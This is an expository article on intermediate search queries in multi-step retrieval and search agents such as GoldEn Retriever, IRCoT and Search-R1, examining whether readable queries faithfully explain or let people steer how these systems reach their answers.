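# Search queries as explanations and controls in multi-step retrieval systems

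## What are intermediate queries, and why would anyone read them?

A multi-step retrieval system searches a collection of documents several times before it answers a question. After each round of reading, it writes a new search string, called an intermediate query, that determines what it reads next. In many of these systems the queries are in ordinary language, so a person can follow them. Since 2019, researchers have argued that this makes the systems easier to understand and lets people step in when a search goes wrong.

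These systems exist because some questions can't be answered with a single search. One example from the dataset HotpotQA is "Which novel by the author of 'Armada' will be adapted as a feature film ..." HotpotQA contains about 113,000 of these "multi-hop" questions, which crowd workers wrote so that each needs facts from two Wikipedia articles. Qi, Lin and colleagues (2019) use the Armada question to show the difficulty in *Answering Complex Open-domain Questions Through Iterative Query Generation*. The question doesn't name the author, Ernest Cline. His Wikipedia page shares some words with it, such as "Steven Spielberg" and "film", but Qi notes in a blog post on the work that searching for those words doesn't find the page. Someone has to look up *Armada* first, find out who wrote it, and then look up the author. Across HotpotQA's development questions, one search with the full question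 retrieved both of the needed documents only about 37% of the time.

Some multi-hop questions already contain the names the system needs to search for. About a quarter of HotpotQA questions are comparisons, such as whether Giuseppe Verdi and Ambroise Thomas were both opera composers. A reader learns very little from seeing the system search for one name and then the other. The reader learns more when the system has to find a name that isn't in the question. If the question asks which government position was held by the actress who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*, a good second query is "Shirley Temple", which shows the reader whom the system identified as the actress.

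### The retrieval loop

Let $q$ be the question and $q_k$ the query that the system writes in round $k$. The search engine answers $q_k$ with a ranked list of documents, $D_k$. The context $C_k$ is all the text the system has in front of it when it writes $q_k$; at the start this is only the question, so $C_1 = q$. Each round then has two steps:

$$q_k = G(q, C_k), \qquad C_{k+1} = C_k + D_k$$

$G$ is the query writer, and the plus sign means the system appends the new documents to what it already has. In the Armada example, $q_1$ is a search for the novel, and $D_1$ includes the novel's page, which names the author. The context $C_2$ therefore contains the words "Ernest Cline", and the system can use them as $q_2$. $D_2$ then includes Cline's page. The system reads everything it has gathered and answers *Ready Player One*.

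Qi and colleagues fixed the number of rounds at two because every HotpotQA question needs exactly two documents. In a search agent, a language model decides after each round whether to answer or search again, and what to search for.

Because each query depends on what earlier queries retrieved, mistakes carry forward. Suppose the first search returns pages about the Spanish fleet of 1588 and none about the novel. Then $C_2$ does not contain Cline's name, and a system that can only reuse words from its context cannot search for him. The main reason to read the queries is to catch and correct such mistakes. A person who sees "Spanish Armada" as the second query knows at once what happened and could type a better one.

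### How a search engine uses the query

The search engine in such a system is called the retriever, and there are two main kinds. A sparse retriever matches the words of the query with the words of the documents. BM25, the standard example, scores a document higher the more often it contains the query's words, and gives rare words more weight. A dense retriever uses a neural network to turn each document into a vector, or list of numbers, in advance. It then does the same for the query and returns the documents whose vectors are closest to the query's.

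Dense retrievers can match a question to a passage that uses different words. In *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) give the example of a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings* and a useful passage that says "villain". On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, their dense retriever placed a passage with the answer in its top 20 for 78.4% of questions, against 59.1% for BM25. BM25 did better on another dataset, SQuAD, by 68.8% to 63.2%. Karpukhin and colleagues suspect this is partly because SQuAD's annotators wrote their questions after seeing the passage and so reused its words.

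The choice of retriever affects how much a readable query tells a person. With a sparse retriever, one can point to the shared words that brought a document up, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still lists this ease of debugging among the reasons to use one. With a dense retriever, the query is just as readable, but the reason for the match lies in the vectors. Some systems use a vector as the next query and never write a text query at all. According to the survey *Retrieving and Reading* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2021), text queries are easy for people to understand and control but depend on the vocabulary, while vector queries avoid that limit but lose the interpretability.

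### Who writes the queries

In 2019, Qi and colleagues used a small neural network to write queries. It selected a span of text from the question or from the pages retrieved so far and sent that to the search engine, since it could not compose a sentence.

By 2022 researchers were prompting large language models to write these queries. Self-Ask has a model break the question into sub-questions and sends these to Google. *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions* (Khot, Sabharwal and colleagues, 2022) introduced IRCoT, in which the model reasons one sentence at a time and uses each new sentence as the next query. One example asks in what country the roller coaster Lost Gravity was manufactured. The ride's own page does not give the country, but once the model has written a sentence naming the manufacturer, Mack Rides, that sentence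 can retrieve a page that does. In *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), the model writes a thought in free text, then a separate search command, and then reads the result. It learned this format from six worked examples in the prompt.

Since 2025, much of the work has used reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Other researchers tend to study Search-R1 (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) as their example. *ReSearch* (2025) describes a similar agent. Both agents learn without human-written reasoning steps to imitate.

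How a system produces its queries affects what a reader can learn from them. If a span-picking model searches for "Ernest Cline", the name must have come from the text in its context. A large language model can write "Ernest Cline" in its very first query because the name appeared in its training data. In IRCoT, the reasoning and the query are the same string, so they always match. ReAct and Search-R1 generate them as separate pieces of text, and the format doesn't require them to match.

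### What a run looks like

The full record of a run is its trajectory. In Search-R1, a trajectory has four kinds of block, each between its own pair of markers: a think block with the model's reasoning, or thoughts; a search block with the query; an information block with the retrieved passages; and an answer block. When the model closes a search block, the surrounding software pauses the model, runs the search, inserts the top three passages and lets the model continue. If the model produces neither a query nor an answer, the software inserts "My action is not correct. Let me rethink." A reader could easily mistake those sentences for the model's reasoning.

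Jin and colleagues give an example in which an agent is asked for the city and state where the singer behind a women's fragrance called Curious was born. The agent's first query is "Curious fragrance information", and the top passage mentions Britney Spears. Its next query, "Britney Spears birthplace", returns a passage that lists McComb, Mississippi. The agent now has the answer, but it searches once more, for "McComb, Mississippi location", before responding.

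For comparison, they asked the same question of a model they had trained similarly but without a search engine. It identified the singer as Beyoncé and answered Houston. That model had only its parametric memory, the knowledge it gained in training. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020) contrasts this with knowledge in an outside collection of documents, which people can inspect and revise directly. A search agent has both, and a reader can't tell from a correct answer alone which one it came from.

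The training signal does not distinguish thoughts from queries either. Search-R1's outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is right, so the model gets no credit for a sensible thought or a clear query. The training objective also lightly penalizes drift from the original model's way of writing, but no part of it measures whether a person could read the queries.

Researchers mostly score these systems with three measures. Exact match is the share of answers that are identical to the reference answer. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It is the harmonic mean of the fraction of the answer's words that are in the reference and the fraction of the reference's words that are in the answer. If the reference is "McComb, Mississippi" and a system answers "McComb", the answer scores 0 on exact match and about 0.67 on F1. Recall is the share of gold documents, the ones the dataset's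 makers marked as needed, that the retriever returns. With a 7-billion-parameter model, Search-R1 averaged 43.1% exact match over seven datasets, while a model of the same size with one search per question averaged 30.4%.

Better retrieval does not always produce better answers. When Khot and colleagues ran IRCoT with GPT-3 on the IIRC dataset, recall was 21 points higher than with a single search, but the answer score did not improve. They suggest this is probably because GPT-3 had already learned much of the information needed to answer the questions. If so, the queries in those runs describe a successful search, but the answers did not depend much on what it found.

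### Three claims about readable queries

People who call these systems interpretable may mean any of three things. The weakest claim is that a person can read and understand the queries. A stronger claim is that the queries are faithful, meaning that they correctly describe how the system reached its answer. The third is that people can steer the system by changing its queries. Papers often don't distinguish between these claims. Yao and colleagues, for instance, present ReAct as easy to inspect, and add that people can correct the agent by editing its thoughts. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, say that the intermediate steps show users how an agent broke a complex question into simple searches and used them to reach an answer, which is true only if the steps are faithful.

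A query's readability doesn't show whether the answer depends on it. An agent might search for "Ernest Cline", retrieve the right page, and then answer *Ready Player One* from what it learned about the film in training. The query is readable but misleading about where the answer came from, and replacing it with a search for another novelist might not change the answer. In another system, the queries might be strings of odd keywords that mean little to a reader, even though the answer depends on every document they retrieve.

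*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard terms for the difference between the first two claims. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning behind the model's output. Suppose a waiter recommends the fish because the kitchen wants to use up old stock, but tells the guest it came in this morning. If the guest believes this, the explanation is plausible but not faithful. "The kitchen told me to sell it" would have been faithful, even if the guest disliked hearing it. Jacovi and Goldberg's own example is a judge who relies on a program's account of why a defendant is likely to reoffend. They argue that a convincing but false account may be the worst possible case in that situation.

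The third search in the Curious run shows how hard it can be to tell the difference. Jin and colleagues interpret it as self-verification, in which the agent checks an answer it already has. That is plausible, but the thought just before the query contains no mention of checking. In it, the agent writes that Spears was born in McComb, Mississippi, and then that it needs to find out which city and state that is, which sounds more like confusion. The query fits both interpretations, and reading it more closely will not settle which is right. Jacovi and Goldberg argue more generally that human judgement of an explanation can only measure plausibility. They also warn that "inherently interpretable" is a claim to verify like any other, and they prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is, and on which inputs, rather than simply whether it is faithful.

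Steering is related to actionability, the term Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) use in *From Plausible to Actionable* for an explanation's power to help people make decisions and act on them. They argue that a language model's explanations of itself can be highly plausible and potentially very useful even when their faithfulness is questionable, but also that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. Queries are a somewhat special case because a query is an instruction as well as a possible explanation. The retriever receives the exact query, so editing it changes the search regardless of why the model wrote it, though it is much less certain that the answer will change too.

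Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so faithfulness has to be tested indirectly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the field as relying on proxies that rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions. For queries, one natural proxy is an intervention, which means changing a query or a document, keeping the rest of the run the same, and seeing whether the answer changes. Herrewijnen and colleagues have doubts about such tests because the same model can give different outputs to the same input, so a changed answer may be due to chance. They add that a model can ignore its input and answer from memory, but they accept that if the answer stays the same after its supposed basis is removed, this is evidence that the explanation was unfaithful.

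## Where does the claim that readable queries explain a system come from?

The claim goes back to GoldEn Retriever, the system behind the Armada example. Qi and colleagues presented the system at a language-processing conference in November 2019. "GoldEn" is short for "gold entity", because most gold documents in HotpotQA are Wikipedia pages about a single person, place or work.

Qi and colleagues list among their contributions a way of generating queries that "guarantees interpretability in the multi-hop evidence gathering process". Later, after looking through a sample of queries, they say more cautiously that the queries make the reasoning easier for a person "to verify or intervene as needed". Qi adds in the blog post that people can step in at any time to correct the system's course. These claims are about understanding and steering the system, but the experiments mostly measure how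 well the queries retrieve documents and how often the answers are right.

### The retrievers they called opaque

One of the systems they had in mind also searched repeatedly, but with vectors as queries. In *Multi-step Retriever-Reader Interaction for Scalable Open-domain Question Answering* (2019), Das, Dhuliawala and colleagues use a dense retriever to find paragraphs and a second neural network, the reader, to look for an answer in them. A third network then combines the old query vector with a summary of the reader's internal state to produce a new query vector, which retrieves different paragraphs. Das, Dhuliawala and colleagues trained this third network by reinforcement learning, with the F1 score of the reader's answer as the reward.

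Qi and colleagues object that such a retriever "lacks explainability, which is crucial in real-world applications". On their conference poster, they give GoldEn Retriever a tick for "explainable" and end-to-end neural systems a cross. This criticism is fair for the query itself, since nobody can read the new vector or type a better one. But the retrieved paragraphs are ordinary text, and Das and colleagues print some of them to show their system at work. In one example, the first paragraph gives another name for the disease in the question, and the next paragraph contains the answer. A person can follow that without seeing a query. So GoldEn Retriever's advantage is narrower than the poster suggests. It shows what the system searched for between one set of paragraphs and the next, and it lets people type a different query.

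Besides interpretability, another reason to prefer text queries was that they let Qi and colleagues use an ordinary search engine, which takes little compute to run and doesn't need retraining when someone adds documents.

### How GoldEn Retriever writes a query

The system has two query writers, one for each search. Both are copies of a small neural network called the DrQA Document Reader, which Danqi Chen and colleagues built to answer questions by marking where the answer starts and ends in a text. Qi and colleagues trained the copies to mark the start and end of a search query instead.

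The first query is always a piece of the question, and the system keeps the top five documents it retrieves. The second query writer marks a span in the question or in any of those five documents. A second search adds five more documents, and a separate answer model reads the question with all ten documents.

Copying makes the query writer much easier to train. A text of 1,000 words contains about 500,000 possible spans, far fewer than the number of queries someone could compose freely. Copying also helps readers, because the software can trace each query to the exact words and document it came from.

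GoldEn Retriever's answer model never receives the queries, so they can affect the answer only by changing which paragraphs it reads. The model answers by marking a span in those paragraphs or choosing "yes" or "no". If it answers *Ready Player One*, those words are in a paragraph that one of the searches retrieved. It can't produce a title from parametric memory, but it can still guess correctly, especially on yes-or-no questions.

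The search engine is Elasticsearch, running BM25 over the opening paragraphs of about 5.2 million Wikipedia pages. With a standard setup, the top ten results for "George W. Bush" included "George W. Bush Childhood Home" but not the former president's own page. Qi and colleagues fixed this with rules that favour pages whose titles match the query. A reader would need to know those rules to predict which pages a query will return.

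### Where the training queries came from

HotpotQA comes with gold documents but no example queries, so Qi and colleagues had to generate their own. They call these "oracle" queries because the procedure looks at the document the search is supposed to find. This works because the text the system already has usually shares some words with the next document it needs, and those words often make a good query.

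Qi goes through the Armada case. The question and the novel's page share the words "Armada" and "novel", and searching for them finds the page. Searching for the words that the question shares with Ernest Cline's page doesn't find his page, so the procedure targets the novel first. Once the novel's page is in the context, the context and Cline's page share the words "Ernest Cline", which become the second oracle query. The procedure determines the order of the two searches without any human account of how to break up the question.

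To find the shared words, it ignores capitalization and common words such as "the", and looks for three kinds of overlap: the longest unbroken run of shared words, the longest series of shared words in the same order, allowing gaps, and stretches where a high proportion of the words match. It then copies the continuous stretch of context covering the match, including any unmatched words in the middle. In an example from the paper's appendix, the context contains "the GoldEn Retriever model on HotpotQA" and the target document contains "GoldEn Retriever on the HotpotQA dataset". The resulting query is "GoldEn Retriever model on HotpotQA", although the target doesn't contain "model".

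This usually produces several candidates. The procedure runs each one through the search engine and prioritizes those that return the gold document at the highest rank. If several return the document in the top five, the procedure uses other criteria, such as length.

No one checks whether the query is a phrase a person would use, or whether it expresses what the system needs to find out. For a question about the voice actress in the animated film *Alpha and Omega*, the oracle query is "animated film Alpha and Omega voice", which is an awkward fragment. The trained model searched for the more natural "voice actress in the animated film Alpha and Omega". That is encouraging, but the model had no training signal for readability.

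The query writers learned to imitate these targets, so the training rewarded them for finding the next document. A query that finds the document for an odd reason is as good a target as one that reflects a sensible plan.

### What the system achieved on HotpotQA

The table gives results on HotpotQA's development questions from Qi and colleagues. Every row uses the same answer model and ten retrieved paragraphs.

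| Queries | Both gold documents found | Answer F1 |
|---|---|---|
| The original question, in one search | 36.91% | 38.19 |
| GoldEn Retriever's own queries | 61.01% | 49.79 |
| Oracle query at step one, own query at step two | – | 52.53 |
| Oracle queries at both steps | about 86% | 62.32 |

Almost all of GoldEn Retriever's improvement over a single search comes from the harder of the two documents. The easier one was already among the ten results for 87.85% of questions, and two searches raised this only to 89.91%. On questions that aren't comparisons, where the system often has to discover a name, the share of questions for which it found both documents rose from 27.88% to 53.23%. On the hidden test set, GoldEn Retriever beat the best previously published system, but another system from about the same time, which used the pretrained language model BERT, did better.

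The paper reports an explainability score, which is based on supporting sentences rather than queries. Systems tested on HotpotQA mark the sentences that support their answers, and the score measures how well these match the sentences that crowd workers marked. GoldEn Retriever scored 64.24 F1, against 57.69 for the previous best system, so it often picks the evidence people would pick. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, that is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness, since a system could mark the right sentences without having relied on them.

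### What the oracle experiment shows

The last two rows of the table report the closest thing in the paper to an intervention. Qi and colleagues replaced the system's queries with oracle queries without changing the answer model. F1 rose by 2.7 points with oracle queries at step one, and by another 9.8 points with oracle queries at both steps.

This is good evidence that the queries matter. The answer model was the same in each case, so many of its wrong answers must have been due to what the searches found or failed to find. It also suggests where a person's attention would be best spent. The second query writer has a harder task because it chooses from a much longer text, and when Qi and colleagues tested the two writers separately, the first put its target document in the top five 85.86% of the time and the second only 64.83%. If someone has time to check one query, it should probably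 be the second. (They didn't test an oracle at step two alone, so the table doesn't show how much it would help after a poor first search.)

The oracle result is much weaker evidence about what a person could achieve by editing queries, because the oracle knows which document to find and a user doesn't. One question asks which song a certain group released on 15 January 1999. The second oracle query is "Blue (Da Ba Dee)", which is the answer, so a user who could type it wouldn't need the system. Qi (2020), in *Explainable and Efficient Knowledge Acquisition from Text*, a doctoral thesis that also presents the GoldEn work, acknowledges that nobody could pick this title from a list of songs without already knowing the answer.

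The way Qi and colleagues trained the answer model may also inflate the gain. They trained it on paragraphs retrieved by oracle queries, and inserted the gold documents wherever a search had missed them. Oracle queries at test time therefore give the model input like its training data, while the system's own queries give it messier input. Some of the 12.5 points may come from this mismatch, and the experiment cannot separate its effect from that of the queries themselves.

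However, the oracle isn't a strict upper limit on what people could do, because it can only copy continuous spans. For the song question, Qi and colleagues think a person would search for "Eiffel 65 song released 15 January 1999". No single span contains all of those words, because the group's name comes from a retrieved page and the date comes from the question.

A later experiment gives a rough idea of how much people can help without an oracle's knowledge. In *Cheater's Bowl* (He, Mao and Boyd-Graber, 2022), trivia players searched for answers to hard quiz questions, which they had to work out themselves. IRRR, a successor of GoldEn Retriever, was then given a head start based on their searches. Its accuracy rose from 44.21% to 50.45% overall, and from 27.69% to 37.95% on questions where players had searched at least three times. But in the longer searches, the head start included documents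 that players had chosen, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of changing a query. Some players also knew enough to take shortcuts. One searched for the chemist George Olah straight away, though the question didn't name him.

### What a reader learns from the example queries

The examples that best support the claim are like the "Shirley Temple" query, which supplies a name missing from the question. For the *Alpha and Omega* question, the second query is "Hayden Panettiere". For a question about the company behind the development that includes a building called The Harmon, it is "CityCenter". A reader would usually notice a wrong name in either query easily.

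The best example of a visible mistake comes from the question "Yau Ma Tei North is a district of a city with how many citizens?" GoldEn Retriever first searches for "Yau Ma Tei North" and then for "Yau Tsim Mong District of Hong Kong". The second query names a district when the question is about a city. A reader can spot this without knowing anything about Hong Kong, and can fix it by deleting the query's first five words, which leaves "Hong Kong".

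It is less clear what went wrong inside the system. Qi and colleagues say in the paper that the model selected the wrong entity, but in the blog post Qi describes the same query as overly specific. The model may have selected the district instead of the city, or it may have correctly selected Hong Kong and copied too many words. The query is consistent with both explanations. It also might not have done much harm, because it still contains "Hong Kong" and a sparse retriever could have ranked the city's page in the top five. The reader can correct the query without settling any of this, which is a point in favour of queries as controls, but the answers would matter to someone trying to fix the model.

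In the song question, the group consists of Jeffrey Jey, Maurizio Lobina and Gabry Ponte. GoldEn Retriever searches for "Jeffrey Jey" and then for "Gabry Ponte and released on 15 January 1999". The second query is strange because it starts in the middle of a list of names and runs on into the next part of the sentence. More importantly, every word of it comes from the original question, so it doesn't show what the system learned from the first search. The first five documents may have named the group as Eiffel 65 and the model didn't use the name, or they may not have named it at all. The reader would have to open the documents to find out.

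For comparison questions, however, even perfect queries can explain very little. The oracle queries for the Verdi and Thomas question are the two men's names, which don't show what the system is comparing and would work equally well for a question about which man was born first. They would also be the same whether the system answered "yes" or "no", so they can't help explain a wrong answer.

A query's exact wording also deserves little weight. The first query writer matched its oracle word for word only 51.40% of the time, but still retrieved the right document in most cases. Different spans can often retrieve the same document, so the choice between them may mean nothing.

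### The best case for the claim

The 2019 paper doesn't define interpretability, but in the thesis Qi argues that a good explanation should be communicable, meaning that people can understand it as words or symbols; consistent, meaning that it agrees with what the system does; and ideally controllable, meaning that people can change the system's behaviour by changing the explanation. Qi then defends systems that are "explainable by design", in which one part takes the explanation as its input.

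GoldEn Retriever fits this description well. The search engine receives the query and nothing else from the query writer, so the query can't misrepresent what the system searched for. Anyone can run it again and look at the results. This is an advantage over an explanation produced after the fact, which might have no connection to what the system did.

The argument covers only part of the process, though. A neural network chooses the query, a search engine uses it to retrieve documents, and another neural network produces an answer from them. The query consistently explains what happens in the search engine, but not why the first network chose those words or how the second one used the documents. A reader can trace a copied span such as "Ernest Cline" to the novel's page, but that doesn't show that the model chose it because Cline was the author.

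Qi also proposes a rough formula for the quality of an explanation:

$$Q(E \mid X, Y, a) = I(a(X, E), Y) - \lambda C(E)$$

By this measure, a good explanation is short and lets people predict what the system will do. Here $X$ is the input, $Y$ is the system's output, and $E$ is the explanation. A person $a$ predicts the output from the input and the explanation. $I$ is mutual information, which measures how closely the predictions track the real outputs. $C(E)$ is the effort needed to communicate the explanation, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily to penalize long ones.

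This would be a sensible test for queries. Researchers could show people a question with and without the system's queries and see whether the queries help them predict the system's answer, even when that answer is wrong. "Yau Tsim Mong District of Hong Kong" might well help, since a reader could expect the system to give the district's population. The Verdi and Thomas queries almost certainly wouldn't help. Qi doesn't calculate the score for GoldEn Retriever.

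The claim that readable queries help locate errors is better supported. The researchers had an oracle for each query, and comparing the two showed that the second step was the weak one. Users without oracles can sometimes do something similar. He and colleagues describe a question about Getúlio Vargas, who lost Brazil's presidential election in 1930 and then took power in a coup. IRRR's first search found no page about Brazil, and the system picked a paragraph about the Nigerian president Olusegun Obasanjo. Its next query repeated the first one with "Olusegun Obasanjo" added at the end. A reader who recognizes the name can see that the first search failed and that the mistake affected the second. With a vector query, the reader would have to infer this from the documents.

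### What nobody had tested

The 2019 paper's evidence for the interpretability claim was a handful of example queries and the authors' own reading of them. The paper contains no user study, so it doesn't show whether anyone else understands the queries or notices the bad ones. It also has no experiment in which a person edits a query. The oracle experiment shows that better queries lead to better answers, but a program supplied those queries.

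The claim persisted after systems lost some of the features that made it plausible. *Answering Open-Domain Questions of Varying Reasoning Steps from Text* (Qi, Lee and colleagues, 2020) introduced IRRR as an "explainable and controllable" system, but IRRR no longer has to copy a continuous span. A classifier decides whether to include each word in the context, and the researchers found that pushing it to include more words helped IRRR find the right documents. For a quiz clue about a director whose films include one with the song "High Hopes", IRRR's first query is the clue with the small words taken out, "One director's films introduced cheery song 'High Hopes' describes presidential campaign Grant Matthews". A trivia player typed "high hopes song". Across the questions in *Cheater's Bowl*, queries averaged 12.8 words for IRRR, 7.0 for GoldEn Retriever and 2.7 for the players. Longer queries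 made sense for a system that can read through a dozen results, but they make it harder for a person to see what the system is looking for.

In the same study, He and colleagues showed 31 trivia players queries from both systems and let them click on these or write their own. In a survey afterwards, most players said they understood why the systems had made those queries, which supports the weakest version of the claim. But they doubted that the suggestions improved their searches, and mostly wrote their own. The survey also relied on players' own reports and did not check whether their understanding was correct.

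## What can a query explain in principle, and what can it not?

The trivia players who said they understood the systems' queries may have known what a system was looking for without knowing how it was reaching its answer. Drawing the causes in a run helps show why a person can know one without the other.

### A run as a causal graph

In a search agent, the question leads to a thought, the thought to a query, and the query to documents. The documents lead to the next thought, and after the last round a thought leads to the answer. For the Armada question, with two searches, the chain is:

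question → thought → query → documents → thought → query → documents → thought → answer

An arrow means that changing the item on its left could change the item on its right.

The real graph has more arrows, because a language model has all the earlier text in front of it whenever it writes. The question can affect the second query directly, and so can an old document. Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026), in *Bridge Evidence*, write one round of a search agent as

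$$S_t \longrightarrow \big((\text{thought} + \text{context})_t,\; q_t,\; D_t\big) \longrightarrow S_{t+1}$$

Here $S_t$ is the agent's hidden reasoning state, and $q_t$ and $D_t$ are again the query and its documents. The experiments change the documents but not $S_t$, because nobody can observe it or alter it cleanly. So even a log that includes every thought omits part of the cause.

The path that matters most for explanation runs from the question to the model's parametric memory and then to the answer, bypassing the retrieved documents. For example, a model can answer *Ready Player One* from what it learned in training.

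*Making Reasoning Matter* (2024), a study of written reasoning without search, separates the two routes using causal mediation analysis. It defines the direct effect as the change in the answer when the problem changes but the reasoning stays fixed, and the indirect effect as the change that comes through the reasoning. For a search agent, the bypass is part of the direct effect, and the queries can explain only the effect that comes through the documents. A single run can use both routes, for instance when a model half remembers a title and then finds it on a page.

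### What follows from the query text

A query can explain what a retriever returned if the retriever receives only the query and, with the same index and settings, always returns the same documents for it. Under these conditions, the query text determines the results, and a logged query is a faithful record of the search request, whatever happened inside the model. This also applies to dense retrievers.

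Some systems break these premises. In *AgentIR* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026), the retriever reads the agent's latest thought together with its query. In one example, an agent searches for "backroom studio early 2010s euphoric", which a conventional retriever treats as a search for video game studios. In its thought, the agent makes clear that it wants a composer and guesses that the music is progressive house. On a benchmark of very hard search questions, one agent reached 68% accuracy with this retriever, against 52% with a conventional dense retriever twice its size and 37% with BM25. However, the query is no longer the whole request. Someone who edits only the query leaves the thought in place, which may steer the search back toward its original target.

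The software around the agent can also affect what text the agent sees after a query. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues never show their agent the same document twice, so a query in round three can give the agent different text than it would have in round one.

In most systems, though, the two premises are safe enough. The trouble is that people usually want to conclude more from a query, and each further conclusion depends on a different arrow:

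- To know why the model searched, a reader has to assume that the query came from the reasoning it suggests.
- To know how the model read the results, a reader has to assume that the next thought used them.
- To know that the answer needed the search, a reader has to assume that the model didn't take the bypass.

None of these assumptions follows from the premises about the retriever. They can also fail separately, so Zhou and colleagues score the links between thoughts, queries, documents and answers one by one.

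An example from Mukhopadhyay and colleagues shows how much a reader can reasonably infer from a query. The agent is asked for the political party of the 6th governor of Hawaii, who passed bills to help with global warming. Its first search returns a passage that names Linda Lingle as the 6th governor but doesn't give her party. The agent puts Lingle's name into its next query and finds the party. Since the name is in the passage and not in the question, it probably came from the passage. But the query would have looked the same if the agent had remembered the name.

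### One log, four processes

Suppose a log shows that a model searched for "Armada novel" and retrieved the novel's page, then searched for "Ernest Cline" and retrieved Cline's page, and then answered *Ready Player One*. At least four kinds of model could have produced this log.

One model searches step by step. It has no stored record of who wrote *Armada*, so it gets Cline's name from the novel's page, looks him up, and finds the title there. A second model has the answer in memory from the start and searches to confirm it. It reads the pages and would detect any conflict with its memory. A third model also has the answer in memory but doesn't use the results. It searches because it was trained to search before answering, and it writes "Ernest Cline" from memory.

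The last model succeeds through a chance word match. It searches for the first personal name on the page it has just read, because in training that name was often the title of the next page it needed. It does not represent the fact that Cline wrote the novel. Such a model is plausible because GoldEn Retriever's training queries came from a program that looked for shared words and ignored their meaning. Coincidences in the documents can also lead to the answer. *Demystifying deep search* (2025) gives the example "Who is the father of Kane?", where the names of father and son may appear together on an unrelated page, so an agent can find the answer without following the intended steps.

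The reader sees the same queries in all four cases, and therefore the same documents, because the queries determine which documents are retrieved. Logged thoughts might help, but any of these models could write "I need to find the author of Armada" before its first search. A reader can tell the models apart only if something in the run changes. The table lists the behavior one would expect from an idealized version of each model.

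| Process | Cline's page is missing | Cline's page names a different novel | Another person's name comes first on the novel's page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches step by step | Keeps searching or gives up | Answers with the other novel | Still searches for Cline |
| Knew the answer, searched to confirm | *Ready Player One* | Notices the conflict and could go either way | Still searches for Cline |
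| Knew the answer, ignored the results | *Ready Player One* | *Ready Player One* | Still searches for Cline |
| Chance word match | Keeps searching or gives up | Answers with the other novel | Searches for the wrong person |

No single change separates all four. Removing Cline's page shows whether the answer depended on it, but not whether the search was sensible or lucky.

Researchers who study written reasoning without search have reached similar conclusions. *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (2024) describes a "common cause" structure, in which the instructions produce both the reasoning and the answer, but the reasoning does not affect the answer. This is hard to spot unless the reasoning and the answer contradict each other, and the Armada log contains no contradictions.

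Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, set three conditions for faithful reasoning, where $P$ is the prompt, $C$ the written reasoning and $A$ the answer. The reasoning should be sufficient, meaning that $C$ leaves little uncertainty about $A$. It should be complete, meaning that once $C$ is known, $P$ adds almost nothing to a prediction of $A$, or $I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$. It should also be necessary, meaning that changing $C$ changes $A$. Jia et al. note that necessity "cannot be read off transcripts alone".

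A query can almost never meet the completeness condition, because the same query can serve many different questions, as with the Verdi and Thomas searches. A query log can therefore be only part of an explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg would not treat this as a reason to give up on queries. They call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" that researchers will probably never find. Any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so the two will always differ on some inputs. They prefer to grade faithfulness by degree, for individual inputs if necessary, and this suits queries well. The Armada question is a bad case because the training data will have included a lot of text about a Spielberg film. For a question about an obscure village, the model has less to remember, so the same kind of log probably deserves more trust.

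### Questions that don't need their steps

The bypass matters more because many multi-hop questions don't force a system to go through the steps. In one standard HotpotQA test, the system doesn't search but receives ten paragraphs, two of which are gold. Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a model that reads each paragraph separately and so can't combine facts from two of them. It scored 67 F1, about as well as the best multi-hop systems of the time. Graduate students scored 87 F1 with all ten paragraphs, and 82 when Min and colleagues withheld the gold paragraph that didn't contain the answer.

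They then sorted 100 of the questions that link two pages through a shared name. Only 27 needed both steps. Another 35 were easy because the other paragraphs were weak decoys, and 26 contained redundant clues. Eight were single-step questions, and four had faulty answers.

The *Kiss and Tell* question is among those with weak decoys. Only one actress in its ten paragraphs held a government position, so a system can find the answer without learning who played Corliss Archer. "Shirley Temple" would then be a reasonable intermediate step, but one the system didn't need to reach the answer.

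This objection is weaker against systems that search, because they aren't given ten paragraphs to choose from, and Wikipedia has many actresses who held government positions. When Min and colleagues' model had to use paragraphs retrieved with the original question, its score fell to about 38 F1. But the redundant and single-step questions, about a third of the sample, stay easy regardless of the number of documents.

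Dataset makers responded with questions that were harder to shortcut. *MuSiQue* (2021) builds its questions from chains of single-step questions, where each one mentions the answer to the one before, and keeps those that seem to require the whole chain. Newer models still get around many of them. Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *REALHOP*, took questions that a model had answered correctly, deleted the evidence for one step, and asked again. Their behavioral necessity rate is the share of deletions after which the model no longer gives the right answer:

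$$\text{BNR} = \frac{1}{|I^+|}\sum_{i \in I^+}\frac{1}{|H_i|}\sum_{h \in H_i}(1 - D_{ih})$$

If a model needed every step of the questions it answered correctly with all the evidence, removing the evidence for any one step would always make its answer wrong. Averaged over DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max, this happened 16.6% of the time on HotpotQA and 27.4% on MuSiQue. Deleting a similar amount of background text made almost no difference to accuracy, so the drop came from losing the evidence.

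Tao and colleagues say a model can get around a missing step by remembering the answer, finding other evidence that the dataset's makers hadn't marked, or following surface cues. The low rates therefore don't all come from memory. The models in these tests also received the text instead of searching for it. Still, the results mean an agent can retrieve every gold document with sensible queries and answer correctly without having needed all of those documents.

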